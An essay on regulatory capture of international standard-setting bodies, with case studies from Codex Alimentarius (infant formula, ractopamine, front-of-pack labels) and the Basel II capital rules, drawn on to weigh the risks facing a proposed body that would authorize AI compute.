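# Capture of international technical and regulatory bodies by powerful firms and states, and what it implies for a body that authorizes AI compute

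## What capture means and how researchers detect it

Some proposals would give international bodies power over AI compute, the specialized chips and data centres that train and run large AI models. For instance, the chips might work only while designated bodies keep signing permission for them. Anyone weighing such a proposal has to ask whether the body would serve the public or the firms and governments with the most at stake in its decisions.

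Regulatory capture occurs when a regulated firm, industry or state consistently steers rules, or their enforcement, away from the public interest and towards its own interests. Economists, lawyers and political scientists developed the idea by studying national agencies, mostly American ones. Others have since applied it to the international bodies that write rules for food, banking, telecommunications and financial crime. Capture need not involve bribery, and much of what people call capture is legal.

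### From Stigler to a stricter definition

People suspected regulatory capture before there was a theory of it. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon afterwards became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act. He wrote that the commission's supervision of the railroads under the act was "almost entirely nominal", and that the older the commission grew, the more it would take the railroads' view of things. Scholars have cited the letter ever since as proof that the railroads controlled their regulator. Carpenter and Moss (2014) point out in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* that it proves only that one observer with a stake in the outcome expected the railroads to gain that control.

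George Stigler, a Chicago economist, set out a theory of capture in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that an industry usually acquires its own regulation, and that the design and operation of that regulation mainly serve the industry. His examples were state limits on truck weights and the licensing of occupations. In his theory, industries succeed because a few firms that each stand to gain a great deal from a rule will pay for lobbyists, while millions of customers who each lose a few dollars will not, and most will never trace the loss to the rule.

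Stigler also proposed working out who gains from a regulation and inferring its true purpose from that. His critics have had the stronger argument on this point. The economist Roger Noll observed that every regulation moves income from some people to others, so a researcher who looks for winners, and for organizations that represent them, will always find some.

Carpenter and Moss wrote their definition to close that gap. They define capture as a result or process in which regulation, in law or in application, moves consistently or repeatedly away from the public interest and towards what the regulated industry wants, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Profit alone does not show that an industry has captured regulation, since the profit may be a by-product, a mistake or a coincidence. They write "industry" for convenience, and accept that a labour union or another interest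 could also capture regulation.

Their definition also covers both strict and lax regulators. Stigler described firms that want regulation because it keeps competitors out. Carpenter and Moss think the more common form today is what they call corrosive capture, in which firms work to weaken rules, soften their enforcement or place themselves under the least demanding regulator available. A regulator's strictness alone therefore doesn't show whether it has been captured.

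Capture also comes in degrees. Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, the concluding chapter of the same volume, use a simple formula to separate weak capture from strong. Let B stand for the benefits of a regulation, K for its costs, C for the loss that capture causes, and η for the smallest net benefit at which the regulation is still worth having. Without capture, the regulation is desirable if B − K is at least η. Capture is strong if it pushes B − K − C below η and weak otherwise, so the dividing line is C′ = B − (η + K). Suppose a rule has benefits of 100 and costs of 40, and η is zero. If capture causes a loss of 20, it is weak, because the rule still has a net benefit of 40 that the public would lose if it were abolished. A loss of 70 makes the net benefit negative, so capture is strong and the public would be better off with no rule, or with a new regulator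 built from scratch. Moss and Carpenter suspect that most agencies suffer from weak capture at worst, though they base this on cases that are nearly all American.

Ordinary lobbying is not capture. A bank that sends its supervisor comments on a draft rule wants its views considered. It may fail, win one point in one rule, or be right. Lobbying becomes evidence of capture only when outcomes repeatedly favor the lobbyist and harm the public.

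Reliance on industry expertise is harder to distinguish from capture. *Industry, Regulatory Capture and Transnational Standard Setting* (Berman 2017) attributes firms' growing role in international rule-writing to regulators' need for their knowledge. As tariffs fell, governments turned to harmonizing their product rules, but products were growing more complex and regulators lacked knowledge that the firms had. Nolan McCarty modelled this situation in the Carpenter and Moss volume. He found that in a complex field, decisions can seem to favour industry even when regulators are pursuing the public interest, because they depend on the industry's information. The result may still be better than banning the activity or leaving it unregulated. Reliance on industry data therefore does not prove capture, although it can grow into cognitive capture, in which regulators come to see problems as the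 industry does.

### Two tests for a claim of capture

A claim that an industry has captured a regulator needs support for both what the rule should have been and why the actual rule is different.

Engstrom (2013) notes in *Corralling Capture* that people can present virtually any policy as serving the public interest, so an accusation of capture depends on a benchmark for what regulation would look like without capture. Carpenter and Moss ask that this benchmark be "defeasible", meaning definite enough for someone to show that it is wrong. They do not decide whether it should come from the repeated decisions of democratic majorities or from the cost-benefit calculations of welfare economics. In ProMarket, Carpenter has suggested a shortcut for the United States, which is to take the public interest from the statutes that Congress passed, the president signed and the courts upheld.

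No such shortcut exists for an international body, which has no electorate and no legislature above it. The nearest substitute is the purpose its members gave it, but that purpose may include conflicting goals. The Codex Alimentarius Commission, which writes international food standards, is meant to both protect consumers' health and ensure fair practices in the food trade. A critic could count a labelling rule that informs shoppers but burdens exporters as a success or a failure, depending on which goal the critic applies.

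The other test is whether the outcome would have been different without the party's efforts. It separates influence from access, two words that people often use interchangeably. Access is the chance to be heard by those who write or apply a rule, through a seat, a meeting or a consultation. Influence is a change in the outcome that the party's efforts caused. Codex illustrates the difference. Only governments and the European Union are members, and other organizations attend as observers. Berman reports that industry groups among the observers vastly outnumber consumer groups. Yet the consumers' position prevailed after some twenty years of argument over labels for genetically modified food. Someone counting delegates would have predicted the opposite outcome. The count also would not show how much of the twenty-year delay was due to industry, though Berman thinks a good deal of it was.

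Researchers have wrongly diagnosed capture in well-known cases. In 1927 the US Federal Radio Commission refused to widen the range of frequencies open to broadcasters, and later writers attributed the refusal to quiet pressure from existing stations that wanted fewer rivals. Moss and Jonathan Decker reviewed the historical record and found essentially no evidence of such pressure. Every major interest group, including listeners and manufacturers, had supported the refusal because it kept costs down and protected the quality of existing broadcasts. The commission would very probably have made the same decision even if the stations had not wanted it.

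The accusations against the World Health Organization (WHO) over the swine flu pandemic are incomplete in a similar way. Berman recounts critics' charges that drug companies had funded key scientists in the WHO's pandemic planning, that those companies stood to gain from the guidance the scientists were drafting, and that the WHO did not publicly disclose the conflict of interest. These charges concern motive and access, but they don't establish whether the WHO would have recommended buying vaccine anyway, given that a new strain of influenza was spreading.

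Carpenter and Moss turn the two tests into three things a researcher must show: an account of the public interest that is open to rebuttal, a shift of policy away from that interest and towards the industry's, and deliberate action by the industry that plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift. They acknowledge that this is a high standard, and think the American case that comes closest to meeting it is the Civil Aeronautics Board, a now defunct agency that controlled which airlines could enter the market. In 1975 a senior Justice Department lawyer told a Senate hearing that regulators with broad discretion had generally used it in favour of the people they regulated. Even in the Board's case, Carpenter and Moss find the industry's own part hard to prove.

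The strict standard will miss real cases, as its proponents concede, since even the strongest candidate does not clearly meet it. They accept the misses because they think over-diagnosis is far more common at present. A looser rule would presume capture whenever a regulator keeps adopting what the regulated firms propose. The choice between the two rules depends on which mistake does more harm. A false accusation can discredit a regulator that works and feed demands for its abolition, while a missed case leaves a bad rule in place and the public unwarned. A body that does not yet exist cannot be diagnosed, but evidence that fails the strict standard can still show its designers where pressure would come from.

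### Who can take part, and who objects

Engstrom doubts that any solid evidence of Stigler's kind of capture exists. He notes that scattered interests such as consumers and taxpayers often do well, and that concentrated ones lose, sometimes spectacularly. If he is right, the useful question is why concentrated interests win in some cases and lose in others.

Mattli and Woods, in *The Politics of Global Regulation*, consider international rules the easiest for special interests to hijack. Whether this happens depends, in their framework, on two conditions, which Bazin (2010) sets out in a review with the same title as the book. The first is the forum in which officials draft, apply and police the rules. It may be "extensive", with open meetings and some means of control by citizens, or it may be an exclusive, closed and secretive club. The second is whether people outside the club demand a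 different rule. Those people need information about how the current rule affects them, interests similar enough for them to act together, and a persuasive idea to sustain them through a process that can take many years.

Consumers have little influence over a body's rules if they cannot afford to attend its open meetings, or if it never shows them its drafts, however well organized they are. Codex has the first problem. Its observer rules treat commercial and public-interest groups alike, but industry still fills most of the places. Berman calls this representational capture, an imbalance among the interests represented that leaves a regulator hearing only or mainly from industry and makes it more likely to adopt industry's view. Under the stricter definition, such unequal access is a risk of capture rather than capture itself. Many bodies have the second problem to some extent. Berman cites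 an OECD survey of fifty international organizations, which found that most of them choose which outside parties may take part in their rulemaking.

Medicines offer the clearest example of what a club can do to those outside it. Drug regulators from the United States, the European Union and Japan set up the International Conference on Harmonization with the trade associations of companies that sell patented drugs, to agree common requirements for approving new medicines. Regulators then began applying the same requirements to generic copies. According to Berman, experts agree that this is unnecessary and scientifically unjustified, and it imposes heavy costs on a poorer industry that had no part in setting the requirements. A 2015 reform gave generic makers some rights to take part, but well short of equal ones. The harm to competitors seems clear, but the case for capture is weaker on the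 test of intent, because the conference meant the standards for new drugs and the harm came when other officials applied them to generics.

National regulators have defences against capture that international bodies mostly lack. Moss and Carpenter list judicial review, a press that follows the agency's work and a legal duty to publish draft rules for comment. Berman finds international organizations largely free of such legal constraints. The missing safeguards are a good reason to expect international bodies to be easier to capture, but they do not show how often capture occurs.

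### Capture by a state

Governments can also capture international bodies. A firm usually has no vote and must persuade those who do, whereas a powerful state votes, contributes money and staff, and decides whether to carry out the rules at home. A state captures a body when it repeatedly uses informal influence to obtain outcomes that go against the body's agreed purpose. Informal influence is pressure applied outside the voting rules, through funding, staffing, threats, side deals or the prospect of leaving. A state that only argues and votes for its own advantage has not captured the body, because governments join such bodies partly to pursue their national interest.

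Both tests are harder to apply to international bodies. A state that bends a rule in its favor may serve its own citizens while harming people in other countries, so the benchmark has to be the interest of the whole membership, or of everyone the rule affects. The counterfactual is harder to establish because threats leave few records and weaker governments may give in before anyone threatens them.

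Firms and states also act together. Berman describes how a "club" of developed countries sets standards that build in the interests of their national industries, and how developing countries then follow those standards although their needs differ. An essay in The Regulatory Review on private international standard-setters argues that influence there depends on how well the interested parties are organized at home and how well their national standards organizations fit the international one, not on a state's economic power. That argument concerns private organizations, where governments have less to threaten with.

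The bodies that researchers have studied most have quite different formal arrangements. Besides Codex, they include the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets capital rules for banks; 3GPP, the partnership that writes the technical specifications for mobile networks; the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency for radio spectrum and telecommunications; and the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering and terrorist finance.

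| Body | Members | How it decides | Who pays | Force of its rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Governments and the European Union; industry and consumer groups observe | Consensus, or a majority vote if that fails | Two UN agencies (food and health); host governments pay for committees | Voluntary, but a benchmark in world trade law |
| Basel Committee | Central banks and bank supervisors from a limited group of jurisdictions | Consensus | The Bank for International Settlements, its host | No legal force; members undertake to write the rules into national law |
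| 3GPP | Regional and national standards organizations, whose member companies do the technical work | Consensus, or a vote by a large majority if that fails | The partner organizations; companies pay for their own delegates | Voluntary, but equipment must follow them to work together |
| ITU | Governments; companies and research bodies join its technical sectors | Governments vote on treaties; technical groups mostly seek consensus | Governments, plus fees from companies and other sector members | Radio regulations bind states; technical recommendations are voluntary |
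| FATF | Mostly governments, plus two regional organizations | Consensus | Member contributions | No treaty force; peer reviews and public lists supply the pressure |

Most of these rules are not legally binding, but they are widely adopted. *Rethinking Stakeholder Participation in Global Governance*, by Berman, Büthe and colleagues, observes that more than a hundred jurisdictions have adopted the Basel standards, which a small group of states sets. Bank regulators in countries outside that group have no say in the rules they receive.

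The FATF is somewhat different because much of its power comes from judging particular countries. Engstrom advises worrying most about decisions on individual parties. At least in American law, a choice to pursue one party and not another can go almost unnoticed, whereas a general rule draws attention and objections. For example, the US Justice Department decides case by case whether to join lawsuits that private citizens bring over fraud against the government. Even the department's overseers in Congress had no overall picture of these decisions until Engstrom assembled the first large dataset of the suits. He suggests that researchers may have found so little capture because they have been looking in the wrong place, at rulemaking. A body that issued or withheld permission for particular AI chips would be making the less visible kind of decision.

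## Industry delegates and observers in the Codex Alimentarius Commission

Codex writes general rules and publishes most of its documents, including drafts, written comments and attendance lists for each meeting. Researchers can therefore count the people firms send and, less often, trace what those people achieved.

### From proposal to adoption

A Codex standard normally passes through eight steps. The table follows the 2008 procedure as described in *Why Would International Administrative Activity Be Any Less Legitimate?* (Pereira, 2008) and adds the points where firms can take part. Two UN agencies, the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and the WHO, run Codex.

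| Step | What happens | Where firms can take part |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The Commission decides to write a standard, or approves a committee's decision to write one | Firms can urge a government to propose it |
| 2 | The secretariat consults expert bodies convened by the FAO and WHO and collects scientific data | Governments may submit studies that come from firms |
| 3 | Governments and international organizations comment on a proposed draft, including its effect on their economic interests | Trade associations comment as observers; firms comment to their own governments |
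| 4 | A specialist committee revises the text | Firms attend in national delegations and through observer associations |
| 5 | The Executive Committee reviews the text and the Commission adopts it as a draft standard | Firms attend the Commission in the same ways, but observers may not attend the Executive Committee |
| 6–7 | Governments and organizations comment again, and the committee revises again | As in steps 3 and 4 |
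| 8 | The Executive Committee reviews the text again and the Commission adopts the final standard | As in step 5 |

The committees make most of the decisions. According to Pereira, very little remains to discuss by the time a text reaches the Commission. The Commission can skip steps 6 and 7 by a two-thirds vote, and at its 2008 session it adopted nineteen standards that way and eighteen by the full procedure.

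Firms can influence votes most directly through national delegations. Each government chooses its own delegates, and many bring company staff as technical advisers. Each country has one vote regardless of its delegation's size, but company staff on the delegation can help decide how the country votes. Observers can speak and submit papers but cannot vote. In 2008 an association needed members in only three countries to qualify as an observer, and Pereira counted nine consumer groups among the 157 non-governmental observers.

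Working groups are harder to follow. Between annual sessions, a committee often gives the detailed drafting to a smaller group, which observers may join and which may work entirely online. *What You Don't Know About the Codex Can Hurt You* (Russ, Baker and colleagues, 2021) examines the review of one standard for milk formula. New Zealand and France, both leading exporters of formula, chaired the online group that led the review, together with Indonesia. Russ and colleagues could find no public record of the group's discussions.

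### How trade law gave the standards force

For three decades, a government could ignore a Codex standard with little consequence. That changed in 1995, when the World Trade Organization (WTO) was founded with an agreement on food safety and animal and plant health, the SPS Agreement. It names Codex as the source of international standards for food safety. A government may conform to the Codex standard, base its own rule on it, or set a stricter rule and justify it scientifically. If it does none of these, an exporting country can bring a case against it, and a government that loses and still does not comply may face trade sanctions.

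Lawyers disagree about how much freedom governments have to set stricter rules than Codex standards. In a dispute over European restrictions on hormone-treated meat, the WTO's Appellate Body held that Codex standards are not binding and that a government may choose a higher level of protection. It also required a rational relationship between the stricter rule and an assessment of the risk. Pereira thinks the rulings make stricter protection "virtually impossible". Robert Howse, another legal scholar, thinks they improve democratic debate about risk, because a government has to investigate before it regulates.

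Labelling rules usually come under a separate WTO agreement on technical barriers to trade. In a dispute over the naming of sardines, the Appellate Body decided that Codex standards count under that agreement too. According to *Global Governance of Front-of-Pack Nutrition Labelling* (Thow, Jones and colleagues, 2019), Codex presents its standards as a minimum on which countries can build, but as a result of this decision, a country that goes further may have to defend itself.

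A firm cannot bring a WTO case, so it needs a government to complain on its behalf, and the government needs a standard to cite. A Codex text that suits an exporter can therefore help it against strict rules in many countries.

Attendance at Codex meetings rose after the WTO was founded in 1995. *The Nexus between the World Trade Organization and Codex Alimentarius* (Klotz 2018) counts the participants listed in Codex committee reports from 1963 to 2015. The average number of states attending each year rose from 74 before 1995 to 144 afterwards. The average number of non-governmental organizations, most of them in effect industry associations, rose from 37 to 76, and that of their delegates from 103 to 366. The paper is a preliminary draft, and its averages cannot separate the WTO's effect from other causes, such as growth in the number of states and in the food trade. Still, industry had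 a clear motive to attend once Codex standards carried weight in WTO trade disputes. A body that authorized AI compute would control access to valuable equipment from its first day, so its designers should expect heavy lobbying immediately.

### Infant formula and Thailand's milk law

Codex first adopted a standard for follow-up formula, a milk product for children older than six months, in 1987. New Zealand proposed a review in 2010, and the committee on nutrition had not finished it by late 2022. The dispute concerned marketing as well as ingredients. In its 1981 International Code, the WHO asks governments to restrict the promotion of breast-milk substitutes, and it now applies the code to milk products for children up to age three. Manufacturers want looser rules for the products aimed at older children. Health groups object that similar names and packaging let a company advertise infant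 formula indirectly, a practice called cross-promotion.

Researchers used the participant lists from the committee's eleven sessions between 2009 and 2019 to classify attendees by the kind of organization they represented. Of the 67 observer organizations, 40 (about 60%) were business associations, and fewer than 5% were consumer organizations. Of the 37 members that attended at least nine sessions, 30 included people from the private sector in their delegations. Private-sector representatives made up on average 73% of the French delegation and 68% of the German one. Over the whole period, business representatives averaged 42% of all participants.

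The lists do not show who influenced whom, and countries' positions do not always match the make-up of their delegations. About 59% of the Swiss delegation came from the private sector, and Switzerland is home to Nestlé, the largest formula company. Russ and colleagues nevertheless list Switzerland among the countries that wanted to prohibit cross-promotion, though it sided with the industry on other points. The European Union's own delegation had no private-sector members, but they list the EU among the opponents of that prohibition.

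When Russ and colleagues wrote, the draft text included some of what each side wanted. The committee set higher nutritional requirements for products for babies aged six to twelve months. It also accepted a footnote, which the United States opposed, stating that some countries regulate products for toddlers as breast-milk substitutes. But it removed the term "cross-promotion". The draft barred the labels of follow-up products from referring to infant formula, but did not explicitly forbid them to resemble infant formula labels.

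Russ and colleagues then searched the WTO's archives from 1995 to 2019 for every question, request or complaint about national restrictions on the marketing or sale of milk formula, and found 245. Of these, 135 concerned countries applying to join the WTO, and 110 concerned existing members. Most of the complaints against members came from the United States, the European Union, Australia and New Zealand, all major exporters of formula or milk powder. None was part of a formal dispute. Before 2014 the complaints were mostly about transparency and discrimination against imports, but after that they increasingly concerned scientific justification and conformity with Codex.

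Thailand's experience is the closest this research comes to showing influence. In 2015 the United States and New Zealand questioned a Thai bill that would restrict the marketing of formula. Australia, the European Union and Canada later joined them, and the bill drew 21 interventions in 20 months. Almost all of them questioned its scientific basis or conformity with Codex. The law Thailand eventually passed allowed advertising of food for young children if it did not suggest the food was suitable for infants. It also cut the maximum prison sentence for illegal advertising from three years to one, and the maximum fine from 300,000 baht to 100,000.

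The bill moved the way the exporters wanted after they pressed for it, and the WHO's code provides a benchmark that they did not write. This is much better evidence of influence than a count of delegates, but it isn't proof. Domestic opposition might have produced some of the same changes, and the WTO record shows what governments said, not which companies had asked them to say it. This evidence also concerns a national law, so the exporters' influence over the Codex standard itself is less certain.

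Exporting states have also tried to weaken the influence of the parent agencies, FAO and WHO, over Codex. In 2016 FAO and WHO officials listed eight cases in which Codex guidance or procedures conflicted with the agencies' policies or with UN health initiatives. At WTO meetings over the next two years, the United States argued that Codex should be independent of both agencies, and Argentina joined it in 2018.

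### Front-of-pack labels

Nutrition labels on the front of food packages led to a similar contest. Some governments require warnings such as "high in sugar", while food companies prefer favourable messages. The Codex committee on food labelling took up the question in 2016. In *Understanding the Politics of Food Regulation and Public Health*, Boatwright, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) analysed the committee's documents from 2016 to 2023, classified everyone who took part in developing the guidelines, and studied how each group argued.

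Industry made up 84.2% of the observers, and civil society groups representing public health made up 12.2%. Industry held only 16.1% of the places in national delegations, but officials from ministries other than health held 59.8%. Commercial groups supported positive messages, opposed warnings, and wanted exemptions for products such as sports foods and baby foods. Boatwright and colleagues conclude that the mix of participants "suggests stronger preferences for trade facilitation and commerce over public health". Bloomberg Philanthropies funded their study as part of wider work on ultra-processed foods. The findings are evidence of firms' access and aims, but not of their influence over particular passages in the guidelines.

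Thow and colleagues had earlier interviewed 28 officials, academics and campaigners involved in the same process about how influence worked. Four public-health interviewees described industry representatives telling governments that a health measure violated Codex when Codex's legal meaning was unclear. Such claims can influence policy without any change to a Codex text, since an official who cannot check them may drop the measure. No industry representative agreed to an interview, so the accounts come mostly from people who were worried about industry's role.

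Warning labels have spread nonetheless. *Policy implications of Codex Alimentarius guidelines on nutrition labelling* (Shats, Berasi and colleagues, 2025) reports that at least 40 countries had adopted some form of front-of-pack labelling by mid-2025, and that mandatory warnings were becoming more popular. Governments that acted faced legal and trade threats from industry and its allies. The spread counts against any claim that industry's presence at Codex decided the outcome, though nobody knows how many more governments would have acted without the threats.

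### The vote on ractopamine

Ractopamine, sold by the American company Elanco, is a feed additive that makes pigs and cattle leaner. Countries that used it wanted Codex to set maximum residue limits, which cap how much of the drug may remain in meat. The EU banned both the drug and imports of meat from treated animals. In 2011 the Commission voted 68 to 59, with nine abstentions, against holding a secret vote on the limits. The Office of the US Trade Representative and the US agriculture department said they were "extremely disappointed" and blamed political considerations.

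The Commission returned to the matter in July 2012. According to the US delegation's report, published by USDA (2012), members exchanged views without changing their positions, and Ghana asked for a vote. The EU asked for a secret ballot, which members approved by 92 to 41. They then decided by 68 to 64 to proceed, and adopted the limits by 69 to 67. WHO's *UN food safety body sets limits on veterinary growth promoting drug* gives the same final count and also reports seven abstentions. The limits were 10 micrograms per kilogram in muscle, 40 in liver and 90 in kidney.

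Governments and producers were openly on the same side. In Perishable News' *Harper Government Welcomes New International Standards On Ractopamine*, the Canadian government reported that it had "worked diligently with key Codex members" to win support, and the Canadian Pork Council thanked the country's delegation for its leadership. The standard passed by two votes, so such lobbying could easily have been decisive. Because the ballot was secret, it is impossible to tell which countries changed their minds or why.

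Whether the result harmed the public is also disputed. A joint FAO and WHO expert committee had assessed ractopamine several times and, according to the WHO, found that residues at the proposed levels had no effect on human health. The US delegation said the opposition was mainly about consumer concerns rather than science. Adoption was defensible if the public interest means safe food, but less clearly so if it includes consumers' wish to avoid meat produced with growth drugs. Firms and exporting states worked together, and there is a strong possibility of influence, but the case does not meet the strict definition of capture.

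After the vote, the EU's agriculture ministers deplored the adoption of the ractopamine limits on 22 October 2012 and stressed that their prohibition remained (Agence Europe, *Council concerned at authorisation for Ractopamine*, 2012). The limits did not oblige the EU to admit meat containing ractopamine, but they gave exporting countries a stronger basis for challenging its ban.

### The case for Codex

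Industry representatives at Codex bring knowledge as well as pressure, and Russ and colleagues accept that the value of this knowledge can outweigh a conflict of interest. Many delegates also defend public health. Cambodia, Ecuador and Nepal were among the countries that argued for tighter rules on toddler milk.

Codex also separates the scientific assessment of a risk, which expert committees convened by the FAO and WHO carry out, from the decision about how much risk to accept, which governments make. The experts must declare their interests, and their reports should record uncertainties and minority opinions. This separation protects the science from delegations that dislike the findings, but it also gives the experts great influence over the decision, at a stage where member countries have no representatives. Pereira notes that even unbiased experts cannot avoid making value judgements.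 The protection is weaker where governments supply the evidence. *The Politics of Regulating Foods for Infants and Young Children* reports that such evidence often reflects material from industry groups, and that it is unclear how Codex judges the independence of outside experts.

Pereira argues that Codex should be judged against its realistic alternatives, national regulators and WTO judges, and not against the ideal regulator that critics use. Food companies can also capture national regulators, and he thinks WTO judges are biased towards trade. Codex pools its members' expertise, saves them the cost of litigation, and in his view represents consumers better than a trade dispute would. He suggests it may be "highly imperfect and yet still superior" to the alternatives, though he presents this as a line of research rather than a finding. One weakness of his comparison is that a company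 that has captured its national regulator can bring that advantage to Codex, where the regulator's delegation speaks and votes.

He calls national delegations "easy targets for industry capture". He recommends that governments publish the names of their delegates and the interests they consulted, and include consumer representatives in the delegations. He also recommends screening observers more carefully, but that would not affect company staff in the delegations. A body for AI compute would have the same gap if it kept chip makers and AI companies out as observers but let governments bring those companies' employees as advisers.

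## Early access by banks to the drafting of the Basel capital rules

Unlike Codex, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision met in private while it wrote its most disputed rules, and did not disclose who attended, what they discussed or which outsiders they consulted. Researchers have reconstructed the banks' part from interviews, archives, comment letters and a leak to the trade press. They agree that the largest banks had unusual access to the people drafting the rules, but disagree about how much the banks gained from it.

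### Capital, risk weights and banks' own estimates

A bank lends out mostly borrowed money, including its customers' deposits. The rest of its funding is capital, which comes mainly from shareholders and absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. A bank with €5 of capital for every €100 of loans becomes insolvent if it loses more than 5% of the value of those loans. Its shareholders may still prefer it to have little capital, because debt is cheaper than equity. The tax system favours debt, and lenders charge large banks less because they expect governments to rescue them.

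The Committee's first accord, Basel I (1988), required banks to hold capital of at least 8% of their risk-weighted assets. A risk weight is the percentage of a loan that counts towards that total. Loans to companies had a weight of 100%, so a loan of €100 million needed €8 million of capital. Government bonds had a weight of zero and needed none. Ranjit Lall's *From failure to failure* (2012) describes how banks exploited these broad categories. A loan to a blue-chip company and a retail customer's overdraft carried the same weight, so a bank could lend to the riskier borrower and earn more without adding capital. Banks also moved loans off their balance sheets by packaging them into securities.

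In 1998 the Committee began work on a replacement, Basel II, which it published in 2004. Smaller banks would use a standardised approach, which based risk weights on ratings from credit rating agencies. Large banks could use an internal ratings-based approach if their supervisors approved, estimating for themselves how likely each borrower was to default and, in the advanced version, how much they would lose if it did.

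The Basel Committee's *Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005) sets out the reasoning behind the formula that turns these estimates into capital. Banks expect some losses every year and cover them through interest charges and provisions. Capital is for the losses beyond those, and the formula requires enough of it that, in theory, losses would exhaust it in only one year in a thousand. Without its adjustment for the length of the loan, the formula is:

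K = LGD × { N[ (G(PD) + √R × G(0.999)) / √(1 − R) ] − PD }

K is the required capital as a share of the loan. PD is the borrower's probability of default within a year, and LGD (loss given default) is the share of the loan the bank would lose. N is the cumulative normal distribution and G is its inverse, so G(0.999), about 3.09, represents an economy so bad that only one year in a thousand is worse. R measures how strongly borrowers' finances depend on the economy. Applying N to the term in square brackets gives the share of such borrowers that would default in that year. Subtracting PD removes the defaults the bank already expects.

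Regulators set R themselves. For loans to companies, OpenAfterHours' *Corporate Exposures* has the equation, which simplifies to:

R = 0.12 × w + 0.24 × (1 − w), where w = (1 − e^(−50 × PD)) / (1 − e^(−50))

For a borrower with a reported default probability of 1% and a loss on default of 45%, R is 0.193. Inside the square brackets, −2.326 + 0.439 × 3.090 gives −0.970, and dividing by 0.898 gives −1.079. Applying N gives a default rate of 14.0%. Subtracting the expected 1% and multiplying by 45% leaves 5.86%. The table repeats the calculation for a reported probability of 0.5%.

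| Reported default probability | R | Default rate in the bad year | Required capital | Equivalent risk weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.193 | 14.0% | 5.86% of the loan | 73% |
| 0.5% | 0.213 | 9.8% | 4.17% of the loan | 52% |

On a loan of €100 million, the lower estimate reduces the capital the bank must hold by about €1.7 million, or 29%, even if the borrower is as risky as before. The bank may well believe its estimate. A supervisor would struggle to prove it wrong, because among 200 such borrowers the two estimates differ by one default in an average year.

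### How the largest banks got there first

Lall wanted to explain why Basel II missed the Committee's own aims. The Committee had promised to at least maintain the overall level of capital in the banking system, promote equal competition and cover risks more fully. Its 2006 impact study found that capital requirements could fall by up to 26.7% for banks on the advanced approach, but would rise by 1.7% for those on the standardised approach. An earlier American study had found an average fall of 15.5% for banks on the advanced approach.

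Lall attributes this to timing. Rule-writing takes years, and some parties join it well before others. Those who join early know what regulators are planning, usually through personal contacts. Their proposals shape the first drafts, and regulators then commit money, staff time and reputation to developing them. Lall's *Timing as a source of regulatory influence* (2015) adds that a detailed draft may run to hundreds of pages, and that some of the experts who work on it may have lobbied for it. By the time everyone else reads the draft, regulators have put too much into it to start again.

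The argument applies only where nobody with the power to block the rule reviews it. If a legislature that understands the rule must approve it, latecomers can still block it there. Lall thinks capital rules are too technical for legislatures to check in practice, and the Committee's members were central bankers and supervisors who did not answer directly to voters.

In his account, the group with early access was the Institute of International Finance (IIF), a Washington lobby group for the world's largest banks. Peter Cooke, who chaired the Basel Committee from 1977 to 1988, co-founded the IIF. In March 1995 the Committee's chairman, Tommaso Padoa-Schioppa, met the IIF's managing director, Charles Dallara, at a social occasion, and they agreed to start confidential discussions between banks and supervisors. William McDonough, chairman during most of the work on Basel II, was a close friend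 of Dallara's from his years in banking. Before negotiations began, the IIF had set up its own committee to advise on the new accord.

Lall then traces the internal ratings idea through the drafts. The IIF was pressing for it by November 1997. In September 1998, at the conference where the Committee announced its review, Bank of England economists presented a study that found "significant hurdles" to using banks' own ratings. The first draft, in 1999, covered the idea in a few paragraphs. The IIF published a technical report in favour of banks' models in February 2000, and by the middle of that year the Committee's working group on credit risk was working informally with the IIF to build those models into the accord. The second draft, in 2001, described the approach in detail. The IIF listed the approach among seven areas where the Committee had adopted the IIF's recommendations.

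Small banks mostly learned of the plan from that second draft. An official at an American community bank association told Lall that by then the approach was "already set in stone". The Reserve Bank of India, the People's Bank of China and South Africa's Banking Council objected that the approach favoured large banks in rich countries. When five large developing countries protested at a closed meeting in Cape Town in 2002, McDonough accused them of trying to "derail the whole process". The rules on credit risk changed little between 2001 and 2004.

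Lall finds the same sequence elsewhere in Basel II. The Committee dropped a planned charge for the risks of credit derivatives in 2001 after lobbying by the derivatives industry's trade association. It also cut the risk weight on the safest securitised assets from a proposed 20% to 7% for banks on the advanced approach, but kept the 20% weight for other banks. One former member told him that the Committee had gone too far, and that "in good times, it's hard to go against the banks".

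That admission is better evidence of influence than the friendships are. Lall's benchmark is also strong, because the Committee wrote it and the accord plainly missed it. His claim that the IIF caused the miss is weaker. Basel I's crude weights had given regulators their own reason to want finer measures of risk, and banks' models were the obvious candidate. The confidential talks of 1995 can hardly have had much effect on the Committee's proposal to let banks use their own models for trading losses, though Lall suggests they helped persuade it. The Committee published the 55-page proposal in April, a month after the two men agreed to talk. The IIF had been arguing for such models since 1993, so it may still have had an effect.

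Lall rejects two rival explanations for Basel II. The first is American power, but American legislators attacked the accord for harming their own small banks. The second is the threat that banks would move abroad, but more than 100 countries had adopted Basel I and almost all of them intended to adopt Basel II, so banks had few places to go.

### What Young found in the same negotiations

Kevin Young's *Transnational regulatory capture* (2012) studies the making of Basel II through archives and interviews with participants. Young agrees with Lall that private lobbyists had unprecedented access, but finds that this access often did not give them influence. When lobbyists did influence the accord, they sometimes made it stricter. His doctoral thesis, *Private sector influence and the international political economy of banking regulation* (2010), compares lobbying campaigns at the international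 level and in Canada, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. It finds that campaigns succeeded only under a particular and fragile combination of conditions, and that conflict between businesses strongly affected the result.

Part of this disagreement is factual. Lall examines a few provisions that mattered a great deal to the largest banks, and in each the banks got most of what they wanted. Young looks across many campaigns and finds a more mixed record. Roman Goldbach's study of how nine groups of actors fared in the Basel II negotiations supports Young's view. International banks had 17 positions accepted and 26 rejected, a success rate of 40%. American regulators had 18 accepted and 18 rejected, and the Committee itself had 28 accepted and 17 rejected.

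Goldbach records a success whenever a group's position matches the final accord, whether or not the group caused the match, so the banks' 40% success rate may overstate their influence. It may also understate it, because every position counts equally. Permission to use internal ratings was worth far more to a large bank than most of the 26 points that banks lost, so winning that alone would have been a good result.

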